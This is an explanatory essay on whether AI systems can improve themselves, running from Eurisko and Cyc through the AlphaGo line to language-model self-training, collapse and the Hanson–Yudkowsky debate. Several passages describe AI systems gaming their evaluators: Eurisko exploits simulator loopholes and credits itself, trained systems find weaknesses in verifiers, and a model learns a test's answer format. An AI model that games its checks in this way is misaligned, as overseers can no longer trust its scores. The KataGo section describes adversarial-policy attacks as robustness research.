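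Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand and let Eurisko fight simulated battles for 1,300 hours of computer time. Most human players entered about 20 large ships. Eurisko designed a fleet of 96 smaller ships, slow and heavily armoured, and won the national tournament in 1981. It won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat had removed bad heuristics and rewarded good ones every morning, and he gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%.

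Eurisko had mostly found loopholes in the simulator. For example, a hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. It had become very good at the simulator, but not necessarily at naval warfare.

In mathematics, 500 hours of running produced about 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Specific rules did better than the most general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, which rarely produced anything useful. Eventually, the rules for making rules also stopped producing useful results. Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

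Eurisko is probably the best early test of recursive self-improvement, and its progress tapered off. It shows that a system can rewrite its own rules and still run out of good changes to make. But it was one program on very slow computers, so it can't show that every such system must do the same.

### Cyc and the forecast for 1994

Lenat decided that his programs had stalled because they knew too little, so in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that newspaper writers assume their readers have. His paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* sets out a "Knowledge Principle", that a program must know a great deal about the world to perform a complex task well. In an unexpected situation, the program must also fall back on general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject.

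The plan for Cyc was to enter knowledge by hand only until the system could take over the work. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argued that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so the more they know, the faster they learn. Cyc then had about half a million entries, and he expected about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, it would be cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He jokingly set the date for this change as "September 1, 1994."

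*CYC* (Lenat, November 1995) reported a person-century of work and about a million hand-made axioms, from which Cyc had inferred millions more. That is about 10,000 axioms per person per year, or 40 per working day. The exact shortfall from the 1989 figure is unclear, because an "entry" in 1989 may not have been the same thing as an "axiom" in 1995. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's commercial use, for which staff still interviewed experts and read company documents to add the knowledge it needed. The takeover had not happened by then, after roughly 2,000 person-years of work.

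The later success of language models suggests that Cyc's plan had the wrong order, though one can always argue that Cyc needed ten times more knowledge. Lenat expected a system to need a hand-built foundation before it could learn from text, but language models learned from text without one. He was right that a system with broad knowledge learns new things faster, since a pretrained model picks up a new task from far fewer examples than an untrained one.

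### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that when researchers build in what they know about a subject, it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off and a simpler method overtakes theirs by using much more computing power. The two methods that keep improving with more computing power are search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

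Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a computer using massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover and capture the world's complexity, not what people have already discovered about it.

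The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the winning vision networks contained a great deal of human ingenuity. Their designers built in the assumption, for example, that a cat looks the same in the left half of a picture as in the right, so the network doesn't have to learn what a cat looks like separately for each position. People also collected and labelled the pictures. Brooks thought much of the human work had just shifted to designing the networks and preparing their data.

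Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, made a different objection in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019). He argued that built-in assumptions mostly get in the way when data are plentiful, but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data are scarce. Sutton's lesson therefore holds where data are easy to generate, as in games, where a program can produce as much as training requires.

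Chess has since provided evidence for both sides. Stockfish, long the best conventional chess program, used to judge positions with hand-written formulas that encoded knowledge of chess. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to do this, and by early 2024 they had removed the formulas altogether. But they kept the fast search that people had refined over many years.

### How self-play with tree search works

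The strongest evidence for learning without human examples comes from the AlphaGo line of programs, built by the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero, the first of them to use no human games, learned Go by repeatedly playing against itself and training on the results.

1. A neural network looks at a board position. It gives each legal move a probability *P* and estimates the eventual result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). At the start its weights are random, so both outputs are worthless.
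2. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times. Each time, it follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*), where *Q* is the average result found so far after that move, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, and *c* is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.
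3. The program plays a move that the search tried often, with some randomness for variety. It plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training then adjusts the network. Its probabilities shift towards the share of tries that each move received, and its estimates of the result shift towards what actually happened.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

The formula in the second step balances moves that look good against moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. One move has *P* = 0.6, 80 tries and an average result of 0.50, so its total is about 0.57. A second move has *P* = 0.1, 4 tries and an average result of 0.55, so its total is 0.75, and the search tries it next. If the second move ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 tries, the network learns to give it a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.1.

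The loop works because the network plays better with the search than alone. The network can therefore learn from the search's stronger play, and as the network improves, so does the search. The process can start from nothing because, near the end of a game, the search reaches positions where the rules determine the result. Accurate judgement then spreads back to earlier and earlier positions.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

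The original AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong players, then improved by playing itself. Its inputs included Go concepts, such as whether a group of stones could escape capture. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random play and played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day.

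The learning curve rose steeply and smoothly and then levelled off. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, took about three weeks to reach the level of AlphaGo Master, a later version that had started from human games. It finished with a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

AlphaGo Master had an Elo rating of 4,858, so the Elo formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would score 87% against it. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games. Without search during play, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 3,055.

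The program reached superhuman play very quickly, but its gains slowed as it got better, whereas in an intelligence explosion they would speed up. They slowed because the learning procedure never changed.

DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish. In 100 games against it, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero had to judge positions better to make up for searching far fewer. Chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a fairer match of 1,000 games, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

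AlphaZero's four hours of training are a little misleading, since DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. AlphaZero needed far more experience than any human player gets. Its full nine-hour chess run contained 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. AlphaZero played Go slightly better than AlphaGo Zero, even though it no longer used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

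MuZero (2019) did not use the rules of the game during its search. It looked ahead by predicting the consequences of its moves in an internal representation it had learned. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set records across 57 Atari video games. It still needed a real game to play, which supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result.

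| What people supplied | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games to learn from | Yes | No | No | No |
| Go concepts as inputs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rules for looking ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it learned to predict |
| Symmetry of the board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Search method and network design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for winning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

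Successive Go programs played better even as they lost almost all their engineered knowledge of the game. This is strong evidence against the view that expertise has to come from people. However, the last two rows of the table never changed, and people examined each program to decide what to remove from the next.

### KataGo and the blind spot

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, describes a Go program called KataGo. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, with about one-fiftieth of the computing power. This took 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

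Wu estimated that four of his general changes, such as a better way of dividing effort between quick and careful moves, together made training about 3.6 times more efficient. Two other changes used knowledge of Go. KataGo learned to predict who would own each point of the board and the winning margin, and it received inputs about things like threatened stones. He estimated that these two changes multiplied efficiency by a further 2.6. Engineered knowledge was no longer necessary for superhuman play, but it still greatly reduced the computation required, even in the field where learning from scratch had been most successful.

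A few years later, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported a weakness that this training had not removed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was so poor at ordinary Go that human amateurs could beat it. Training it took no more than about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

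The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo seemed to rate such a group as safe until it was too late to save it. More search helped, but the attacker still won about 72% of games when KataGo looked at ten million positions before each move. The method also worked against other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and in 2023 beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

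Self-play didn't expose this weakness because both players had the same blind spot. A copy of KataGo that hasn't learned that the ring is vulnerable won't attack it, so training has no mistake to correct. The rules of Go would have given the correct result for games with such attacks, but self-play hardly ever produced them.

People then tried to repair it, which is human correction in the sense defined earlier. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), along with two others, training the program against a series of new attackers and using a different type of network. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

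These programs still beat every human who plays normally, but they show a risk of learning without outside correction. A system can far surpass its makers and still keep a mistake that an amateur can exploit, and it may never discover that mistake from its own experience.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky concluded from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero reopened the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky had begun in 2008. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) thought the system favoured his side. Hanson had expected the need for accumulated human knowledge to hold AI back from rapid gains across many fields at once, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and improved. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from many suppliers, but a single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple system.

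Yudkowsky was struck most by how fast Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from having no real chance against a professional to playing far better than one, through better and simpler architecture and without any recursive self-improvement. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world, and answered that people had still taken centuries to learn it.

Hanson replied that he had never doubted fast progress in narrow fields. He was asking whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He said computer science already had simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. In his experience, most software combines many such tools in complicated ways. This fits his older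 view, restated in *How Different AGI Software*, that most innovation comes in small pieces.

I think Yudkowsky was right that learning can succeed without hand-built knowledge, but Hanson was also right that this gives little reason to expect a lone winner. A reader of Hanson's reply objected that similar networks had also worked on images and video games, so Go was the third or fourth example of a pattern. MuZero and later language models have strengthened that objection. But DeepMind's lead in Go did not last. Within two years, outsiders had rebuilt the method from published papers, and Wu had greatly reduced the computing power it needed.

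Yudkowsky later wrote that general systems had turned out to need even less complexity than he had argued. He also concluded that if simply enlarging a system can take it to human level, AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any self-improvement loop takes off, which makes a sudden explosion less certain.

### Why a game is so easy to learn from

The rules of Go determine the winner of every game without error and with very little computation, so a learner cannot get a loss scored as a win. In self-play, the opponent is also always as strong as the learner, so the learner wins about half its games at every stage and always has something to learn.

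A game program can also practise on the actual game, not an approximation of it. In 1983, Lenat included a way to carry out or simulate experiments in his list of conditions for automated discovery. He warned that a program working in a simulator could not go beyond the knowledge the simulator's builders had put in. Given a simulation of Newton's physics, it might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. A computer simulation of Go leaves nothing out, because the rules define the whole game.

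Even a small error rate in the verifier can corrupt what a system learns. Suppose that one in a thousand new ideas is good, and that the verifier passes every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, it will pass the good one and about ten bad ones, so a system that trains on whatever passes will learn mostly from bad ideas, even though the verifier is right 99% of the time. The problem gets worse as the system gets better at finding weaknesses in the verifier, as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic showed on a small scale.

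Some games are hard enough that researchers have gone back to using human examples. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top league of human players in 2019. It began by imitating human games, because random play almost never finds a sensible long-term strategy. The rules still determined who won, but an accurate result at the end of a game does little to help a learner that never does anything worth rewarding.

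### The era of experience

In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, proposed applying these ideas to the whole world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI is close to exhausting what it can learn from high-quality human data, and that imitating people cannot take it beyond what people know. They think future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

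"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes agents that would act over months or years instead of answering one question at a time. Their rewards would come from measurable effects, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results, so people wouldn't have to rate each action in advance. The agents would also learn to predict the consequences of their actions, and might develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human thought.

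People stay involved even in this proposal. If a user asks to get fitter, a network would choose which measurements to reward, and the user's feedback would correct that choice when it goes wrong. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of such feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning. Much like Kelly, they suggest that the time needed to gain real-world experience may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

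Their main existing example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It is a good example of learning from experience, but mathematics is another field where answers can be checked almost perfectly.

A later result comes closer to improving the learner itself. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues at DeepMind, including Silver, let a population of agents play Atari games while a second network adjusted the rule the agents learned by. The resulting rule beat those that people had designed for these games, and it also did well on games not used in the search. This answers some of Walsh's doubts about whether machines can improve at learning as well as at tasks. But people still designed the outer process and chose the games,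 and the rule did not redesign that process.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience. It raised about a billion dollars in 2026, which is better evidence of investors' confidence than of whether the method works.

Learning from experience is already in use in ordinary products. The company behind the programming tool Cursor explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

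0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only if it expects the programmer to accept at least a quarter of the time. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Engineers had chosen the reward, and the verdicts came from people at work. Each round of releasing a model and collecting enough responses took one and a half to two hours, during which AlphaGo Zero would have played more than 100,000 games.

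## Can a language model keep improving by training on its own output?

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determine who wins. A language model can produce practice material just as easily, and on far more subjects, but few subjects have rules that determine which answers are right. In the purest form of self-training, the model also has to sort the good answers from the bad.

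### One round of self-training

Most methods repeat the same four steps.

1. The model answers each question many times, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. A judge marks each answer. The judge can be a program that has the correct result, another model, a vote among the answers, or the model itself, prompted to check its work.
3. The answers with good marks stay and the rest go.
4. Training makes the surviving answers more probable, and the retrained model begins the next round.

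Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge keeps 27 right ones and 21 wrong ones, so 56% of the kept answers are right. A model that learns to imitate them improves to about that level. If the judge instead accepts 60% of both kinds, it keeps 18 right answers and 42 wrong ones, so still only 30% of the kept answers are right, and the model doesn't improve by imitating them.

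In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a fraction *a* of the right ones and *b* of the wrong ones, the share of right answers among those it keeps is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This is higher than *p* only if *a* is larger than *b*. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement from filtering the generation–verification gap:

gap = (average score after filtering) − (average score of all the answers).

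The gap is 26 points with the good judge above and zero with the useless one. It limits how much the model can improve in one round, because a model that perfectly imitates the answers the judge kept is only as good as those answers. Song and colleagues saw some larger gains, but traced them to the model learning the test's required answer format.

The method relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. Song and colleagues measured how far this holds by having models from several families answer each question 128 times and judge the answers. On school mathematics, filtering answers by these judgments either did not improve the smallest models' accuracy or lowered it. Among larger models, filtering removed a larger share of errors as pretraining compute increased, at least when the judgments were collected with the more reliable prompting methods.

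Filtering barely helped on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, answered 41% correctly, and filtering added less than one percentage point. A model that has not learned a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, but a small model may be unable to do either.

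### Why the gains run out

If the judge in the example stayed equally good, three rounds would take the model from 30% to 56%, then 79%, then 92%. But when Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last noticeably longer in larger models.

A likely reason is that judges repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers because they contain errors it never detects, and it rejects the rest. The first round removes every wrong answer the judge can detect, so the second round removes nothing and the model stays at 56%. If the judge's mistakes were random, each round could catch some of the wrong answers the last one missed. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones was similar, since neither copy of the program could detect the danger.

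The answers also become less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. Over several rounds, Song and colleagues saw pass@*k* rise for small *k* and fall for large *k*. The models gave their usual right answers more reliably but stopped giving some rare ones, perhaps because the judge had not marked them as right.

Audrey Huang and colleagues explain self-improvement as "sharpening". A model spreads its probability over many possible answers, and self-training concentrates it on the answers the model already rates highest. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time. If sharpening makes it always give its most likely answer, its accuracy rises from 40% to 100%. But if the right answer started at 35% and a wrong one at 40%, accuracy would fall from 35% to zero.

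So sharpening helps a model whose most likely answers are usually right. Huang's group proved that filtering and retraining is an optimal way to sharpen a model if good answers are already probable enough to appear in the sample. The theorem is about the method's efficiency and doesn't guarantee that any particular model will improve much.

A majority vote among a model's answers to a question is a simple way to find the one it gives most often. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), found that the vote was right more often than a single answer on three of their test sets, so the model can learn from the vote. Once the model nearly always gives the same answer, it can learn nothing more this way, even if that answer is wrong.

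### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early example is STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to the right answer for training. When the model failed, they showed it the right answer and asked it to explain why that answer was correct. They repeated this process until accuracy stopped rising. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the model reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 60% for the same model trained to answer directly. People supplied the questions, the answer key and a few worked examples. Nobody checked the reasoning, so bad arguments that happened to reach the right answer also went into training.

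In SPIN, a method from 2024, a model learns to prefer the answers in an existing dataset to those its previous version wrote. Its average score on a group of benchmarks rose from about 58 to 63 over four rounds, with smaller gains each time. The SPIN paper proves that the process settles only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. SPIN is therefore a good way to get more from existing examples, but it has no mechanism for improving a model beyond them.

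DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed in January 2025 that a model can keep improving on its own output for much longer when its answers are checked reliably. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with its pretrained V3 model and gave it no worked solutions. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, and simple rules rewarded correct results and the required format. Over thousands of training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. It also began to write longer solutions and reconsider its reasoning.

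R1-Zero's gains carried over to problems that were not in its training, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore added written examples and further training for the version it released for general use. R1-Zero learned to solve problems from its own attempts, but people had supplied the problems and the answers and tests used to check its solutions.

### Models that write their own problems

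Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published a few months later, also removed the human-written problems. One model both proposes and solves the problems. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the true output. As solver, it has to predict the output from the input, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right.

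The process started from a single program that returned its input. A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained about 10 points on average across programming and mathematics tests. It gained about 15 points on mathematics alone, although this training used only coding tasks. The researchers still chose the three kinds of task, the reward and the pretrained model.

R-Zero, also from 2025, works without the Python interpreter. It uses two copies of a model, one to set mathematics problems and one to solve them, and takes the majority vote among the solver's attempts as the correct answer. A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6 points on mathematics and 7 on general reasoning. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of voted answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

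Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that, as the loop continued, Absolute Zero's proposer tended to drift towards trivial programs like the one it started from, and R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined. They attribute such plateaus to a lack of "learnable information" in the new problems. A sum the model can already do contains too little information, while a string of random digits contains plenty but has no pattern to learn. As the solver improves, the proposer has to keep finding problems between these extremes, which becomes harder when both roles use the same weights. Liu and colleagues recommend increasing the model's size as the loop continues and supplying new information from outside.

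Lack of variety makes this worse. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several leading models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. GPT-5.5 produced about 11 kinds when given no examples. The number reached 29 when a model's prompts drew on a whole pool of example tasks.

Essays and advice are harder still, because they have neither a true output nor an answer to vote on. Another model can judge them, but Yu and colleagues found that length, formatting or a confident tone can easily mislead such judges. On 150 examples designed to test this, GPT-5.1 chose the better answer only 54% of the time, rising to 75% when it was given written marking criteria.

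Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, try to do without a judge altogether. A proposer model writes a question and a hint, and a second model, the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward depends on how much less probable the hint makes the generator's first answer. If *p* is the probability of a token in that answer without the hint and *q* its probability with the hint, the reward is the average over all tokens of

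ln(*p* / *q*),

minus penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. If every token's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward would be about 0.22 before penalties. Training then teaches the generator to prefer the answer it gave with the hint, so that it can eventually manage without one.

Within several rounds, the method raised scores by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow open-ended instructions, and by 5.2 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam with 30 problems. The AIME gain suggests that practice on open-ended questions transfers to mathematics, but it amounts to only between one and two problems. People still supplied the pretrained models, the instructions to the proposer, the penalties, and the rule for choosing which pairs of answers to train on.

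G-Zero doesn't check that hints are true, so a misleading hint can also earn a reward if it changes the generator's answer. Huang and colleagues prove that at least one round will produce a nearly optimal generator, but only for an idealised version of the method. The theorem assumes that quality follows a simple linear formula, that the questions cover a wide enough range, and that answers with hints are seldom worse than answers without them. In an open-ended subject, a judge would have had to establish the last assumption.

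### What makes self-play collapse

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested why these loops so often break down. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and predict their output, much as in Absolute Zero. They varied a filter that admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice, and the solver's reward, which depended either on the true output or on agreement among the solver's 16 attempts. They repeated the experiment in a toy language in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number.

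| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the toy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, the model learned even when it was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. The Python runs failed without the filter under every reward tested.

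The agreement reward fails because sixteen identical wrong answers earn the full reward. Within about 200 steps of unfiltered training, the solver's answers to the same problem almost always matched and were almost never right. Every attempt then earned the same reward, so training had no differences in reward to learn from.

Rewarding the true output failed because the proposer began to write programs whose output can change from one run to the next, such as one that prints a set of words in whatever order Python stores them. No solver can reliably predict such output. The toy language has no such programs, and in that language the solver roughly kept its original ability even without a filter.

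Pu and colleagues also found that letting even a small share of faulty programs through the filter can do damage before test scores show it. When the filter let through 5% of them, the solver's agreement with itself began to diverge from its accuracy in training, while its test score hardly changed. At 20%, the model still scored 65%, but at 40% it scored 0.4%.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. The loop still depends on the outside world, because the filter runs each program and compares the results. This outside check is now used to choose questions rather than to mark answers. Even with the strict filter, learning slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440, by which time fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the training pool.

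### How close does self-judgement come to an answer key?

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-judgement directly with true answers. It uses puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. A program can generate any number of these puzzles with answers that are certain to be correct, and adding people makes the puzzles harder.

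Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters began at 31.0%. It wrote several solutions to each puzzle and checked each solution several times. Training then used only the confident verdicts to make solutions the model had judged right more probable than those it had judged wrong.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round of self-judgement | 40.7% |
| Self-judgement with feedback and revision | 42.2% |
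| Three rounds of self-judgement | 44.1% |
| Self-judgement, from easy to hard puzzles | 44.8% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% |
| Best result with true answers | 53.3% |

Self-judgement worked, but one round with true answers helped more than any self-judged method. The third round added less than a point at best, and in some settings it made the model worse. The model still had room to learn, since a round with true answers after one self-judged round raised its score to 53.2%.

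The abilities also transferred only partly to harder puzzles. On puzzles with six to eight people, accuracy rose from 10% to about 20% after three rounds of training in which the model judged its own answers. Accuracy reached 30% after one self-judged round followed by one round with true answers. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training may bring out a model's latent abilities, but that it did not reliably teach the model to solve much harder problems.

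The limits of a 4-billion-parameter model may not apply to the much larger models that AI companies train privately. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters gained almost nothing from one round of self-judgement. A model with 12 billion, which could criticise and revise its solutions over several turns, reached 52.8%, against 53.6% with true answers. Song and colleagues also found that larger models tend to benefit more from judging themselves. But even if self-judgement became as good as an answer key, it would only replace the key, and training with an answer key doesn't speed up from one round to the next.

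Self-training gives similar results in ordinary mathematics. Yu and colleagues report that the scores of two mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 rose until the third round, from 37.1 to 40.3 for the smaller model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the larger. Later rounds added little or lowered the scores, probably because mistakes in the models' own labels had built up.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

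The sharpening account raises the larger question of whether training by trial and reward, even with a perfect judge, teaches a model something new or only brings out what it learned in pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many.

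Suppose, for example, that a pretrained model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. With 256 attempts at each, it will solve about 92 of them. Reinforcement learning might then produce a model that always solves 90 of the problems and never solves the other ten. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 90% and the original scores 1%. With 256 attempts, the trained model still scores 90%, but the original scores about 92%.

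One reply is that the experiments were too short and too narrow. Also in 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model with reinforcement learning for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. AlphaZero had already shown that reinforcement learning can turn random play into great skill at a game.

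Training that only brings out existing abilities can still let a model solve problems it almost never solved before, by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps in a row, and a model gets each step right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a quadrillion attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it completes the proof about 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability matters less for the prospects of an explosion than whether the pretrained model succeeds often enough to give training something to reinforce.

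Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, found that this approach is powerful but limited. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model a hard programming problem with no way to check its answers. The model wrote related problems and reference programs for them, which a Python interpreter ran to produce tests. It trained on these problems before returning to the original. For example, when the original problem asked for the greatest common divisor of certain groups of numbers, the model practised finding the largest whole number that divides at least a given number of items in a list.

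If *s* is the share of attempts that solve a practice problem, the proposer's reward for it was

1 − 2|*s* − ½|,

which is 1 for a problem the solver gets right half the time and 0 for one it always or never solves. The model's success rate on the original problems rose by 35 percentage points. The method failed when the model had almost no chance of solving the original problem before this practice. It also trained a specialist for each problem, so the result doesn't show that such gains can accumulate into a generally better model.

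### Model collapse and the replies to it

Removing the judge entirely can make a model worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by fine-tuning a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then training each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this deterioration model collapse.

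The main cause is that rare things disappear. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a fact, a random sample of 1,000 sentences will miss it 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact never produces it, so later generations can't recover it.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, gives an exact result for a simplified version of this. Measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in *N* outputs from the last one, the expected diversity after each generation is

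(1 − 1/*N*) × the previous diversity.

Half the diversity is gone after about 690 generations with 1,000 outputs, and after about 690,000 with a million. So this form of collapse is certain in the long run but can be very slow. Real networks can lose diversity much faster because they also make errors when they learn.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the alarming experiments threw away the original data, which no sensible developer would do. They showed for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, that error grows with every generation if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level if the data accumulate. They found similar results in experiments with small neural networks. This should reassure developers who fear that AI text on the web will ruin their next model, but it shows only that the error stays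 bounded, not that the model improves.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a tiny share of synthetic data mixed with real data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The quality of the synthetic data matters, though, so this result doesn't rule out all of it. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies an abstract learner whose training examples include its own past outputs. It proves that remedies resembling data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering work in some cases and fail in others.

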